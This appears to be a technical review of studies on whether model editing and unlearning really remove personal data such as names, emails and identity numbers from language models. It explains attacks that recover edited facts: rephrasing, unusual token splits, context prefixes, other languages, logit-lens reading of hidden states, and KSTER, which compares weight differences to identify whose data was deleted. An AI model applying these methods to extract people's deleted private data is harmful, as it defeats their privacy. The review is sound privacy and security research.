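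Results on other models vary widely. With the Empty Response defense on GPT2-XL, rephrasing recovered 6% of the answers after edits with ROME and 50% after edits with MEMIT. On Llama-2-7B, the Max-Entropy defense kept the success rate of logit lens attacks below 5%, but rephrasing still recovered 53% of the answers.

### Adding paraphrases to the edit

The Input Rephrasing defense edits several wordings at once, applying Fact Erasure to the original prompt and five paraphrases of it. In all four columns of the table, the attack was more successful against this defense than against Fact Erasure on the original prompt alone. On zsRE with ROME, recovery rose from 15.6% to 29.1%.

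The defense worked only when the attacker used exactly the same paraphrases as the developer, so the edit seems to have covered little beyond six particular prompts.

Patil and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. A rank-one correction may have too little freedom to satisfy six prompts, so it works less well on each one. Consistent with this, the rewrite score with ROME fell from 94.8% to 80.6% on zsRE. But it fell by less than one point on CounterFact, where the defense also failed.

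More aggressive edits lowered the attack's success but made the model much less accurate on other facts. On CounterFact with ROME, accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points on random facts and 27.8 on neighboring ones, compared with 0.7 and 6.2 for the ordinary version of the defense.

A result in the appendix suggests that almost all of this damage came from the fine-tuning rather than the paraphrases. Constrained fine-tuning with Fact Erasure on the original prompt alone left 29% of answers recoverable and lowered the score on neighboring facts by 27.0 points. Adding the paraphrases reduced recovery to 13%, and the drop on neighboring facts stayed at 27.0 points. So here, training on extra wordings did help against new ones. Whether a gentler form of training could keep this benefit is an open question.

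### The same words in unusual tokens

A paraphrase changes the words of a prompt, so it may also change how strongly the prompt cues the answer. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, kept every character of the prompt and changed only how it is split into tokens.

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, such as "Joan| Pell|worth". The vocabulary also contains shorter pieces, so "Jo|an| P|ell|wor|th" is a valid split of the same name. Models are trained almost entirely on the standard split but usually process the others correctly. An unusual split produces different hidden states, so an edit fitted to the standard split may not act on them. Ashuach and colleagues inserted random characters into prompts, which changes the text as well as the tokens.

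The attacker needs the edited model's weights to run it privately, feed it any sequence of tokens and read its hidden states. A hosted chatbot accepts text and splits it into tokens itself, so its users can't choose the tokens directly. The attacker doesn't need the original model, its training data or any further training.

Baser and colleagues tested six editing or unlearning methods, including MEMIT, on five open models with 8 or 13 billion weights. They used six sets of facts, none of them private. They split each prompt in 30 random ways and took the model's most likely continuation each time. On average, 38.6% of the unusual splits brought back the old answer. Averages for individual combinations of model, method and dataset ranged from about 20% to 59%.

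This percentage is a share of splits, while the 29% for paraphrases is a share of facts, so the two aren't comparable. It also needs a baseline, because an unedited model sometimes gives wrong answers to unusual splits too. For facts about real authors in Llama 3, 70.1% of the splits gave the right answer before any edit, and 43.8% still did after MEMIT.

To recover a particular fact, the researchers built a search they call Toketive. It works as follows:

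1. Run the prompt with its standard split and save the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, about a third of the way through the layers.
2. Try other splits and measure how similar each one's hidden state is to the saved one (by cosine similarity).
3. Keep the splits with intermediate similarity. If the hidden states are too similar, the edit still applies, and if they are too different, the model loses track of the fact.
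4. Discard continuations that contain the edited answer, and rank the remaining ones by how often they occur.

The test covered only facts whose edits had succeeded in the ordinary sense. The old answer was the most frequent continuation for 60.9% of these facts and among the five most frequent for 74.5%. With random splits and no similarity filter, these rates were 30.7% and 36.9%.

Toketive can also indicate whether a fact has been edited. It flags a fact as edited if the current answer often changes when the split changes. Its average F1 score, which combines missed edits and false alarms, was 84.2%. Someone who suspects that Pellworth had her address deleted could therefore check using only the edited model.

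The result strengthens the case that edits depend on the exact hidden states they were fitted to, because a change in wording can't explain it. Covering a list of wordings also looks hopeless, because each one can be split into tokens in many ways. "Joan Pellworth's email address is" has 33 characters, so there are up to $2^{32}$ ways to split it, or about 4.3 billion. The vocabulary allows only some of these, but still far too many to edit one by one.

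Baser and colleagues nevertheless tried a defense of this kind on Llama 3. They ran MEMIT, searched for a split that still gave the old answer, ran MEMIT again on that split, and repeated the process. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. The last column shows how much the probabilities of related facts changed, relative to a single MEMIT edit.

| Method | Splits that recover the old answer | Change in related facts |
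|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 32% | 1.0× |
| Repeated MEMIT, 2 iterations | 14% | 3.3× |
| Repeated MEMIT, 3 iterations | 9% | 6.7× |
| Repeated MEMIT, 4 iterations | 4% | 8.6× |
| Fine-tuning | 8% | 5.2× |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning is less suitable than editing because of its side effects. Their results support this when the comparison is with a single MEMIT edit, but fine-tuning did better than three iterations of MEMIT in both columns. A developer who wants this much protection might do better to give up on local edits. The side effects may be smaller in practice, though, because the experiment used pairs of facts chosen for their very similar hidden states.

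### Context that brings the old answer back

Xie and colleagues kept the question unchanged and put other text in front of it. Besides the question about Joe Biden described earlier, they tried repeating the old answer and adding the Wikipedia summary of that answer.

The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with the Wikipedia summary. PMET, r-ROME and AlphaEdit are later methods related to ROME and MEMIT, while MEND uses a second network to compute the edit. Generalization is the score on ordinary paraphrases of the edited prompt. The last column shows how often the model returned to the old answer.

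| Method | Generalization | Specificity | Old answer returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 65.3% | 47.6% | 35.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 80.5% | 52.4% | 49.5% |
| ROME | 94.9% | 85.1% | 55.0% |
| MEMIT | 94.1% | 86.1% | 52.8% |
| r-ROME | 92.4% | 86.8% | 55.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 83.9% | 89.0% | 72.5% |
| PMET | 85.6% | 90.0% | 70.3% |

A high generalization score did not keep the old answer from returning. ROME generalized to paraphrases far better than MEND, yet the old answer returned more often with ROME. The return rate followed specificity much more closely, and the methods that disturbed other facts least were also the easiest to reverse. The pattern was similar when the old answer was repeated before the prompt, except that MEMIT did better than its specificity would suggest. Seven methods are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is consistent with the drawbacks of the two previous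 defenses.

These rates overstate how often context would undo an edit, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where such context had already worked.

The researchers also tested whether the later attention modules cause the effect. After a ROME edit, switching off the attention heads that carried the old answer lowered that answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised the new answer's only from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads are therefore a cause, but something else keeps the old answer fairly likely without them. The researchers suggest that changing the later attention layers might make edits more durable, but they didn't test this.

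All three kinds of prefix require the old answer, which limits their use against personal data. An attacker with a short list of possible numbers could try each one and see which the edited model favors, but the study includes no such test.

### Paraphrased questions against a retrained reference

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) included a retrained reference model. The researchers had added the facts to existing models by fine-tuning, so they only had to repeat the fine-tuning without the facts to be deleted.

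The UGBench benchmark covers 13 unlearning methods. Most of these retrain the model on the data to be forgotten, and none is a locate-and-edit method such as ROME. Part of UGBench uses TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. These answers can't be known from any other source, so they are a better stand-in for Pellworth's data than university locations are.

The main measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens. The table compares the reference with the 13 methods and PerMU, a new method from the same paper. The TOFU results are for LLaMA2-7B and the others are for Phi-1.3B.

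| Question | Reference | 13 methods | PerMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, rephrased, 1% of data deleted | 15.5% | 29.1–69.0% | 17.9% |
| TOFU, rephrased, 5% deleted | 12.3% | 53.4–70.6% | 31.6% |
| TOFU, rephrased, 10% deleted | 12.1% | 41.2–70.7% | 40.9% |
| Another name for the subject | 17.0% | 48.8–87.3% | 75.3% |
| Reversed question | 17.0% | 54.8–86.3% | 55.3% |
| One further step of reasoning | 19.1% | 67.7–94.8% | 68.1% |

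If an edit deletes the answer to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", the reversed question is "Who is Prince William's father?" A question that adds one step is "When is the birthday of Prince Charles's son?"

Judged against the reference model, none of the 13 methods achieves removal in any row. The gaps are larger than they may look, because the probabilities are per token. A ten-token answer has a total probability of about 1% at 65% per token, but less than one in a billion at 12.3%.

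The failure to generalize that Wang and colleagues describe only partly explains the TOFU results. When used to delete 5% of the data, the 13 methods left the correct answers with probabilities of 79% to 98% under the original wording, higher than under the new wording. The models had barely unlearned the original questions, partly because the researchers tuned each method to preserve their other abilities.

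One method trains the model to say it doesn't know, while also training it on the data to be kept. This clearly suppressed the correct answers without removing them. The model's replies to the original questions overlapped with the correct answers slightly less than the reference model's did (36.6% against 39.6%), so the method would seem to have worked if judged by the replies alone. But the average token probability of the correct answer was 87.1%, compared with 14.6% for the reference model.

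The researchers also measured the probability of reworded answers to the deleted questions. With 1% of TOFU deleted, the unlearned models gave these answers average probabilities between 9.5% and 17.5%. The comparison has no figure for the reference model, so it is unclear how much of this probability comes from leftover knowledge. Even without that knowledge, a model can give a fairly high probability to a fluent sentence that repeats words from the question.

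PerMU tries to lower the probability of the answer and its variants together. It adds random noise to the prompt tokens that most affect the output, usually the subject's name, so the model no longer recognizes whom the question is about. If $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ the noisy one, PerMU trains the model towards

$$p(y \mid x') - 0.1\,p(y \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the next token. The first term resembles the output of a model that doesn't know the fact, and the second pushes down whatever the model still expects from the original prompt.

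With 1% of the TOFU data deleted, PerMU nearly matches the reference probability on rephrased questions, and a faster version that adds noise to the whole name falls slightly below it, at 14.8%. But with 10% deleted, PerMU leaves more than three times the reference probability. It also has little effect on questions that require one more step of reasoning. Its effect on differently worded answers is small too, with a result of 9.1%, compared with 9.5% for the best older method in that comparison.

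### Asking in another language

Someone could also ask in Spanish for Pellworth's number. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, using 4,434 synthetic texts containing names, jobs, phone numbers and email addresses. They fine-tuned three open models on the English texts only, then asked questions in English, Chinese, Spanish, German, Japanese and French.

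One study measured leakage by the mean reciprocal rank of the target's tokens, in which a token the model ranks first scores 1, a token ranked second scores 1/2, and so on. DEPN, an existing method that finds privacy neurons from English text and switches them off, lowered the score by 23.2% in English but by only 10.0% to 13.8% in the other languages tested.

Dong and colleagues found a possible explanation using the logit lens. The models' hidden states for different languages were most alike in the middle layers, where the private data began to appear, and separated again near the output. They then looked for privacy neurons in each language, calling those shared by all six languages universal and the rest language-specific. Switching off the universal neurons had the largest effect. Switching off those specific to Spanish, for example, helped with questions in Spanish but had little effect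 on the other languages.

Their defense, MPNC, switches off both kinds. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the six-language average score from 0.62 to 0.43, while DEPN lowered it to 0.53. MPNC also did slightly less damage than DEPN to the model's general text prediction. On LLaMA3.1-8B, MPNC did no better than DEPN in English (0.50 against 0.49), but it lowered the six-language average to 0.46, compared with 0.53 for DEPN.

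A score of 0.43 still means the targets' tokens tend to rank near the top. Some of these tokens may be guessable from the person's name, since one record pairs Hiroko Sasaki with the address hiroko_sasaki@outlook.org. The study has no reference model and reports average ranks, not the share of complete phone numbers or addresses that an attacker would obtain.

### Would better generalization be enough?

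These attacks work because an edit covers some prompts and misses others. An attacker who can only send prompts would get nothing useful from an edit that held for every prompt, and there is some evidence that wider coverage helps. Adding paraphrases to constrained fine-tuning more than halved the success of the rephrasing attack, four iterations of MEMIT left only 4% of unusual splits effective, and PerMU came close to the reference model when little data was deleted.

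The usual generalization scores don't measure whether the old answer can still be recovered. In the study by Xie and colleagues, ROME scored 95% on paraphrases, but a suitable context still brought back the old answer in more than half of the test cases. To check for this, developers would need to sample many answers to each prompt and include prompts that the edit was not fitted to.

Wider coverage has also tended to damage other facts, though the damage might be smaller for some personal data. The neighboring facts in CounterFact have the same answer as the deleted one, so making "Spain" less likely everywhere does obvious harm. Nobody else has Pellworth's identity number, so a model could stop producing it entirely without harming other facts. Her email address is harder to remove safely because it shares a domain, and perhaps some neurons, with her colleagues' addresses. None of the defenses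 in this section was tested for that kind of damage.

Better generalization also wouldn't necessarily protect against someone who has the weights. An edit can change the output for every prompt but leave the answer readable in the middle layers, where Wang and colleagues still found it after unlearning. A developer could reasonably prioritize generalization for a hosted chatbot, but would also have to test the hidden states before publishing the weights.

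## Testing neuron edits on real email addresses and synthetic identity numbers

Most of the edits described so far deleted public facts, such as the country a university is in. Other researchers have edited individual neurons to delete phone numbers, email addresses and identity numbers, which take several tokens and are often harder to guess. Their edits made the data harder to extract, but none of these studies shows that it was removed. One of the attacks used to test REVS, the most thoroughly tested method, mostly fails even on an unedited model.

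### Switching off neurons in BERT

In *DEPN*, an early attempt, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base on the Enron emails. BERT is a small, older model that fills in blanks instead of continuing text. They picked 20 phone numbers that it had memorized, looked for the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to them, and fixed 200 of those neurons at zero, about 0.5% of the model's feed-forward neurons.

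They measured leakage of phone numbers by exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of possible phone numbers, and the rank is the true number's position when the model orders all of them by probability. Each extra unit of exposure halves the rank.

The edit lowered average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, which moves a typical number about 62 times further down the list. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.11. A BERT model never trained on the emails had an exposure of 1.58, so the edited model still ranked a typical number nearly 300 times higher than that model did.

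That gap doesn't prove suppression, because the comparison model wasn't trained on any Enron emails. A reference model retrained on all the other emails would have learned, for instance, that many Enron numbers start with Houston's area code, 713. Fixing three digits shortens the list of possible numbers by a factor of 1,000, a difference of about ten units of exposure, which could account for the whole gap.

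In the paper's other tests, switching off the same number of random neurons lowered exposure from 15.54 to 12.48, so more than half of the benefit didn't depend on finding the right neurons. The effect also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. For numbers that had followed "Contact me at" in training, exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77 with that prompt, but only from 13.41 to 12.96 with "My phone number is". Wu and colleagues call the method robust because exposure fell for every wording they tried, but the edit would barely have hindered someone who used the second prompt.

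The method also worked less well for larger requests. To delete 1,000 numbers, the researchers switched off 2,000 neurons, which lowered exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03 and raised perplexity to 3.81.

All the leakage tests used the model's output probabilities. Wu and colleagues did not read the hidden states, retrain the edited model, or try to extract complete phone numbers. They also tested names, but the scores are hard to interpret. They define the measure as an average of reciprocal ranks, which cannot exceed 1, but report values of 1.21 before the edit and 1.15 after it.

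### How REVS edits a neuron

REVS changes neurons instead of switching them off. It first chooses the rarest tokens in the target, because an attacker needs every token to recover the string. In Joan Pellworth's email address, these might be the pieces of her surname. Editing a common token like ".org" would do more damage to the model. REVS then finds layers where the chosen tokens rank high in the hidden state and picks the privacy neurons there. It converts each neuron's column of weights into scores over the vocabulary, lowers the target token's score until the token reaches a chosen lower rank, and converts the result back into weights.

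Ashuach and colleagues tested REVS on email addresses, web addresses and synthetic social security numbers, the nine-digit identity numbers used in the United States. The models had memorized the email and web addresses during their original training. The researchers found 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses in Llama-3-8B, and 288 email addresses in GPT-J. They taught the models the synthetic social security numbers by fine-tuning them on 200 sentences that contained the numbers.

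The memorized email addresses are closer to Pellworth's situation, since her data was also in the original training documents. But nobody can guess the synthetic numbers, so if an attack recovers one, the model must have learned it during fine-tuning.

### Three attacks and a score

All three attacks are white-box, and each produces a list of candidates for every token in the target.

- The logit lens attack reads each layer and takes the tokens at both ends of the ranking. The least likely tokens are included because an edit that pushes a token down too far can make it conspicuous.
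- The delta attack takes the tokens whose scores change most between one layer and the next.
- The perturbation attack inserts random characters into the prompt, then reads the layers as the logit lens attack does. It tests whether the edit depends on the exact prompt.

Ashuach and colleagues don't count successes and failures. They score how far down the attacker's list the target is. If $r$ tokens are ranked above a target token, the token's score with a list of length $k$ is

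$$\min\left(\frac{r}{k},\,1\right) \times 100$$

A token at the top of the list scores 0, and one outside the list scores 100. At a given layer, the whole string gets the highest score among its tokens, because the attacker needs every token. The resistance score uses the layer where the attack works best.

Suppose the developer has edited two tokens of Pellworth's address, "Pell" and "worth", and $k$ is 100. The table shows invented counts of the tokens ranked above each one. Neither token is close to the bottom of the ranking.

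| Layer | Above "Pell" | Above "worth" | Score at this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 240 | 900 | 100 |
| 20 | 12 | 35 | 35 |
| 32 (output) | 150 | 3,000 | 100 |

At layer 20, "Pell" scores 12 and "worth" scores 35, so the string scores 35. This is the string's lowest score at any layer, so its resistance to this attack is 35.

An attack success rate would count both "Pell" and "worth" as recovered under the rule used by Patil and colleagues, because both are among the 100 most likely tokens at layer 20. An average resistance of 50 could mean that every target is halfway down the list and the attack finds all of them, or that half the targets are at the top, half are off the list, and the attack finds only half.

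The lists are also much longer than those of Patil and colleagues, who allowed 20 guesses in total. Taking 100 tokens from each end of the ranking in all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B gives up to 6,400 candidates for each token of the target. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that an edit works than surviving 20 guesses, provided the attack can find the target at all.

### Results on emails and identity numbers

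The table gives Ashuach and colleagues' 2024 results for GPT-J with $k = 100$. Efficacy is the score at the model's output for the prompt used to fit the edit. Specificity is the percentage of other memorized strings that the model still completes correctly. The last three columns are resistance scores. Higher is better in every column.

| Data and method | Efficacy | Specificity | Logit lens | Delta | Perturbation |
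|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity numbers** | | | | | |
| Unedited | 0 | 100 | 0 | 95.1 | 26.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 55.8 | 61.7 | 55.6 | 97.0 | 58.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.5 | 84.2 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 90.9 |
| REVS | 99.95 | 70.3 | 99.95 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| **Emails** | | | | | |
| Unedited | 0 | 100 | 0 | 83.8 | 44.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 55.6 | 1.7 | 28.5 | 85.8 | 78.1 |
| MEMIT | 88.2 | 58.1 | 79.6 | 86.2 | 77.1 |
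| REVS | 97.2 | 69.0 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 82.6 |

REVS hides the synthetic numbers almost completely from the logit lens. On emails, it does nearly as well at the output (97.2) but considerably worse in the middle layers (81.1), so some addresses are still fairly easy to read there. MEMIT shows the same drop between the output and the middle layers.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that strings memorized during pretraining may be more deeply embedded in the weights than strings learned by fine-tuning. This is plausible, and it would mean that experiments on synthetic data make deletion look easier than it is. But the two kinds of data also differ in their tokens and in how often the model saw them, so the results don't show that this is the cause. In the later experiments on Llama-3-8B, REVS was again weaker on emails and web addresses than on the synthetic numbers.

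REVS's advantage over MEMIT is also smaller than it appears from the efficacy column alone. On identity numbers, MEMIT preserved 84% of the other memorized strings, while REVS preserved only 70%. REVS still had a slightly higher overall score (81.5 against 78.1) because its edits worked better on other sentences leading to the same number. On emails, REVS did better than MEMIT in every column.

A specificity of 69% means that the model no longer correctly completes about three in ten of the other memorized addresses. Few developers would mind if the model also forgot the private addresses of people who hadn't asked for deletion, but it would be a problem if it started giving out a wrong address for a hospital or a help desk. The loss shows that an edit aimed at particular people's addresses also affects other people's, as one would expect if the addresses share neurons.

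### Why the logit lens defenses did poorly

Ashuach and colleagues also tried the Max-Entropy and Head Projection defenses. Both did poorly, although Max-Entropy with ROME had kept the success rate of logit lens attacks on GPT-J to about 2%.

The most obvious difference is that Patil and colleagues deleted one fact at a time, whereas Ashuach and colleagues edited all the targets before running any attack. Across the 15 layers that Patil and colleagues defended, there are 15 readings to control for one single-token answer and 1,500 for a hundred such answers. The same small set of weights has to control all of them without affecting other strings. A change that hides one address may also undo part of the change that hid another.

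The scoring may contribute too. If the developer sets the Head Projection threshold at the tenth most likely token, a target token can satisfy the defense when 10 others are more likely, yet score only 10 out of 100. Max-Entropy does not control the order of the tokens, so if it flattens the probabilities only partly, the target may still be the most likely token by a small margin and score 0.

The relative importance of these possible explanations is unclear. A simple experiment would apply the same defenses to one email address at a time to see whether their scores recover. The poor results are still the relevant ones for a developer with many deletion requests.

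### An attack that fails before the edit

An attack that can't find the data before an edit provides little evidence about the edit. The unedited GPT-J outputs the memorized strings when prompted, so its resistance score under the logit lens attack is 0 for both kinds of data. But under the delta attack, it scores 95.1 on identity numbers and 83.8 on emails, which means that at least one token in most targets was far down the attacker's list, or missing from it, before anything was deleted.

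The latest version of the results has the same problem. Delta scores before any edit already range from 84 to 95 on GPT-J and from 91 to 97 on Llama-3-8B, so a score in the nineties is very weak evidence that the edit worked.

Compared with the unedited model, REVS improved the delta score on emails the least, from 83.8 to 87.1, or about a fifth of the way to 100. It raised the perturbation score from 44.2 to 82.6, or 69% of the way, and the logit lens score from 0 to 81.1.

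The delta attack may be weak partly because it compares the raw scores for each token, not the probabilities. In any given layer, nearly all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary have a probability close to zero, so only a few probabilities can change much. Raw scores can change a lot even for tokens that the model would never output, and those tokens can push the target out of the top 100. The Probability Delta attack of Patil and colleagues, which compares probabilities, recovered many answers.

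The perturbation attack has a similar weakness in one case, identity numbers in Llama-3-8B, where it already scores 92 before any edit. The extra characters apparently disrupt the prompt so much that the model no longer recalls the number. For that combination, only the logit lens attack is very informative about the edit.

Ashuach and colleagues combine the three resistance scores by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. For REVS on emails, this is

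$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{81.05} + \frac{1}{87.08} + \frac{1}{82.63}} \approx 83.5$$

The unedited model gets a combined score of 0 because its logit lens score is 0, so the combined score doesn't show that the model already scores high on the delta attack. Without the delta attack, REVS would score 81.8 instead of 83.5, and MEMIT would score 78.3 instead of 80.7. REVS would still be ahead, so including this weak attack makes both methods look somewhat safer but does not explain the difference between them.

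### Recovering one token or the whole string

Scoring a string by its best-hidden token is reasonable if the attacker has to recover all of it without help. Long strings are hard to recover even when an attack narrows down every part. Suppose each digit of Pellworth's identity number is a separate token, and an attack reduces each digit to five options. The number of combinations left is

$$5^9 = 1{,}953{,}125$$

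This leaves about two million possible numbers, 1/512 of the original billion. An attacker who picked 20 at random would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including her number.

However, the same result would be strong evidence of suppression. If the attack picked five digits at random for each of the nine positions, all nine lists would contain the correct digit only once in 512 attempts, so we would expect this less than once across 200 identity numbers. If it happened for 50 of them, the edited model would clearly still hold information about the numbers, even if a thief could not yet use it.

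The two million combinations may not protect her for long either. Someone with the weights could run every combination through the model, or add up the middle-layer scores of its tokens, and sort the results. This takes little computing for strings this short. Whether the correct number would rank near the top depends on how much information the edit left behind, which scores for individual tokens don't measure.

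In other cases, hiding a single token isn't enough. Suppose the tokenizer splits Pellworth's number so that "731" is one token, and the edit hides that token but leaves the rest readable. The string scores 100 because its best-hidden token is off the list. But an attacker would have only 1,000 numbers to try, so 20 guesses would have a 1 in 50 chance of success, compared with 1 in 50 million for 20 blind guesses.

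Email addresses are worse because the rarest token in Pellworth's address is probably part of her surname, which an attacker looking for her address already knows. The edit would therefore hide the part that is easiest to fill in. For a guessable string like this, a better test would give the attacker the person's name and count how many complete addresses the attack recovers.

A model trained without the data also wouldn't necessarily score 100. Suppose it recognizes that two digits come next and ranks the 100 possible pairs first, in random order. The correct pair would be about halfway down, on average, and score around 50. An edit that pushes the pair thousands of places lower gets a better score, but the pair then ranks far below where it would if the model had never seen the number. Ashuach and colleagues compare edited models with unedited ones, not with a reference model retrained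 without the data. For the synthetic numbers, training a reference would have taken fairly little compute, as it did for Wang and colleagues.

### Choosing neurons with the help of a name-free model

DEPN and REVS look for neurons that help produce the private string, but many of those neurons also help with ordinary text. In *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) try to distinguish the neurons that leak private data from those that help with ordinary text. They consider an organization that has fine-tuned a model on its own records and wants to stop the model from leaking the names in them. Their method, JEPA-PRUNE, uses a second model trained on the same records with the names removed.

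The second model sees made-up words in place of personal data, such as "Tavomi" for "Parker", as well as versions with the data masked. Part of its training teaches it to give both versions of a record similar hidden states, so that these reflect the content of the record more than the identity of the person. Both models are small add-ons to the same base model, which makes their hidden states comparable. The method then works as follows:

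1. Find up to 100 records where the fine-tuned model leaks a name. The test masks the name and has the model rank 50 candidates. A record qualifies if the fine-tuned model ranks the true name first and the base model does not.
2. Measure how far the fine-tuned model's hidden state for each record is from the name-free model's hidden state for the same record with placeholders such as "[FIRSTNAME]".
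3. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to this distance. Repeat the estimate with placeholders in the fine-tuned model's input too.
4. Give each neuron a score that is high if it contributes mainly when the real name is present.
5. Set the neurons that stand out in the most records to zero.

The score in step 4 is

$$S = \frac{C_{\text{name}} - C_{\text{placeholder}}}{|C_{\text{name}}| + |C_{\text{placeholder}}| + \epsilon}$$

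where the two $C$ terms are the contributions from step 3 and $\epsilon$ keeps neurons with negligible contributions from getting high scores. Ignoring $\epsilon$, a neuron that contributes 0.08 with the name and 0.02 without it scores 0.6. One that contributes 0.80 and 0.70 scores only 0.07, even though the difference between its contributions is larger. It is active either way, so it probably does something other than recall the name.

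The search covers attention as well as feed-forward layers. In one comparison on Mistral-7B, about half of the chosen neurons were in attention. When the researchers pruned the same number of neurons from the feed-forward layers alone, the ranking attack from step 1 found 11.6% of names, compared with 9.6% when they pruned from both. The difference is small, but it fits Xie and colleagues' finding that attention can restore an answer after an edit to the feed-forward weights.

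### Extraction before and after pruning

For their main extraction test, Shaaban and Elmahallawy drew 10,240 samples from each model without a prompt. They counted a name as extracted if it appeared in the training records but never in samples from the base model. They used one set of synthetic texts with labeled personal data and one set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. Random pruning removed as many neurons from each layer as targeted pruning did, 1.6% of the total in both cases. Perplexity is measured on unseen text and given relative to the unpruned model.

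| Method | Names, synthetic texts | Perplexity | Names, court cases | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 474 | 1.00 | 126 | 1.00 |
| Random pruning | 489 | 1.15 | 80 | 1.06 |
| DEPN | 91 | 258 | 8 | 128 |
| JEPA-PRUNE | 59 | 0.86 | 9 | 1.16 |

Targeted pruning cut the number of extracted names by a factor of eight on the synthetic texts and fourteen on the court cases. Random pruning had no benefit on the synthetic texts and only a limited one on the court cases, so the choice of neurons clearly matters here. The model with targeted pruning also predicted unseen synthetic texts better than the original, probably because the original had fitted its training records too closely.

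DEPN also reduced extraction, but it severely damaged the models, raising perplexity at least 26-fold in every model in the study. It did much less damage in its original tests on BERT. Shaaban and Elmahallawy had to adapt it for models that continue text, so some of the damage may come from their adaptation.

The benefits of JEPA-PRUNE vary between models. On Mistral-7B, it lowered the ranking attack's success rate on the synthetic texts from 49.2% to 6.6%, and perplexity improved. On Llama-3.2-1B, random pruning worked about as well on the same texts. Removing 3.2% of the neurons at random lowered the attack's success rate to 3.7% and multiplied perplexity by 1.48, while targeted removal of 1.6% lowered it to 4.7% and multiplied perplexity by 1.79. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, even the smallest targeted cut in the main comparison, 0.8%, multiplied the Llama model's perplexity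 by 55.

Less aggressive pruning may be enough. Removing only 125 of the 163,840 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B lowered the ranking attack's success on the synthetic texts from 12.0% to 7.0% and raised perplexity by less than 1%. The attack ranks 50 candidates, so random guessing would succeed 2% of the time.

### How close the pruned model comes to one without the names

The study also attacked the models trained without names, which are closer to a retrained reference than an unedited model is. On the synthetic texts, 56 names were extracted from Gemma-2-2B trained on records with the names masked, and the ranking attack succeeded 5.3% of the time. After JEPA-PRUNE removed 3.2% of the neurons from the model trained on real names, 29 names were extracted, and the ranking attack succeeded 5.0% of the time.

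By these two measures, pruning did as well as never training on the names. The comparison is imperfect because automatic software had masked the names and may have missed some, so the masked model may have seen part of the data. The model trained on made-up words used human-checked labels instead, and the attack extracted no names from it. But that model had learned to write invented words where names belong, so the attack would be expected to extract none even if the model would otherwise have guessed a few common names.

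JEPA-PRUNE is also a poor fit for a request like Pellworth's. The researchers chose the neurons using one group of records and measured leakage on another. With Gemma-2-2B, pruning neurons chosen from ten records lowered the ranking attack's success on 301 other records from 40.9% to 12.6%. The pruned neurons seem to support the recall of names in general. This is useful for an organization that wants its model to stop naming anyone, but the results don't show that a developer can delete one person's data and leave the rest intact.

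Protecting names also doesn't protect other types of data. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, pruning based on leaked names cut the ranking attack's success on names by more than half, but barely changed its success on organizations (from 33.9% to 33.6%) and reduced it only slightly on locations (from 15.5% to 13.3%). To protect email addresses or identity numbers, a developer would probably have to base the pruning on records that leak them.

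Shaaban and Elmahallawy test only black-box attacks, excluding attackers who have the weights. They warn that the pruned names may resurface if someone fine-tunes the model again or stores its weights at lower precision. The drop from 474 names to 59 is a substantial improvement for a model that stays on the developer's servers. The logit lens results on REVS, in which some memorized email addresses remained readable in the middle layers, are more relevant to a published model.

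## Working out who was deleted by comparing the weights before and after

An attacker who has both the original and the edited model can compare their weights to find out whose data the developer deleted, then ask the original model for that data. Sun and colleagues built such an attack, KSTER. After MEMIT edited 100 facts at once, KSTER identified at least 94% of their subjects.

KSTER takes the data itself from the original model, so it would work even if the edit had removed all of that data from the edited model. Its success is therefore not evidence that the edit only suppressed the data.

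### What the attacker has

The main version of the attack is white-box. The attacker has:

- the weights of both the original and the edited model
- the editing method and its settings
- the matrix $C$, which summarizes the keys of ordinary text
- a list of candidate names and a list of candidate prompts, which include the true ones

Unlike the logit lens and rephrasing attacks, KSTER doesn't start from the question.

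The last two requirements are fairly easy to meet. The attacker can estimate $C$ by running public text through the original model, and 100 samples from Wikipedia were enough for a full-strength attack on MEMIT. The list of names can also be very long, as the results below show.

KSTER first finds the name, then the question. The attacker then puts the question to the original model.

### How a ROME edit reveals the name

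Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones gives the correction $\Delta W$. For ROME, this is

$$\Delta W = \frac{r_*\,k_*^{\top}C^{-1}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

where $k_*$ is the key at the end of the person's name and $r_* = v_* - Wk_*$ is the change in output that the developer wanted. The attacker knows neither vector, but can multiply $\Delta W$ by $C$, which cancels $C^{-1}$:

$$\Delta W\,C = \frac{r_*\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

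The denominator is a single number, so every row of this matrix is a multiple of $k_*^{\top}$. The unknown $r_*$ affects only the length and sign of each row. Any nonzero row therefore gives the direction of the key that the developer edited.

The attacker puts each candidate name into a generic sentence, such as "The mother tongue of Joan Pellworth is", and records the key at the name's last token. The best match is the candidate whose key has the highest absolute cosine similarity to the rows.

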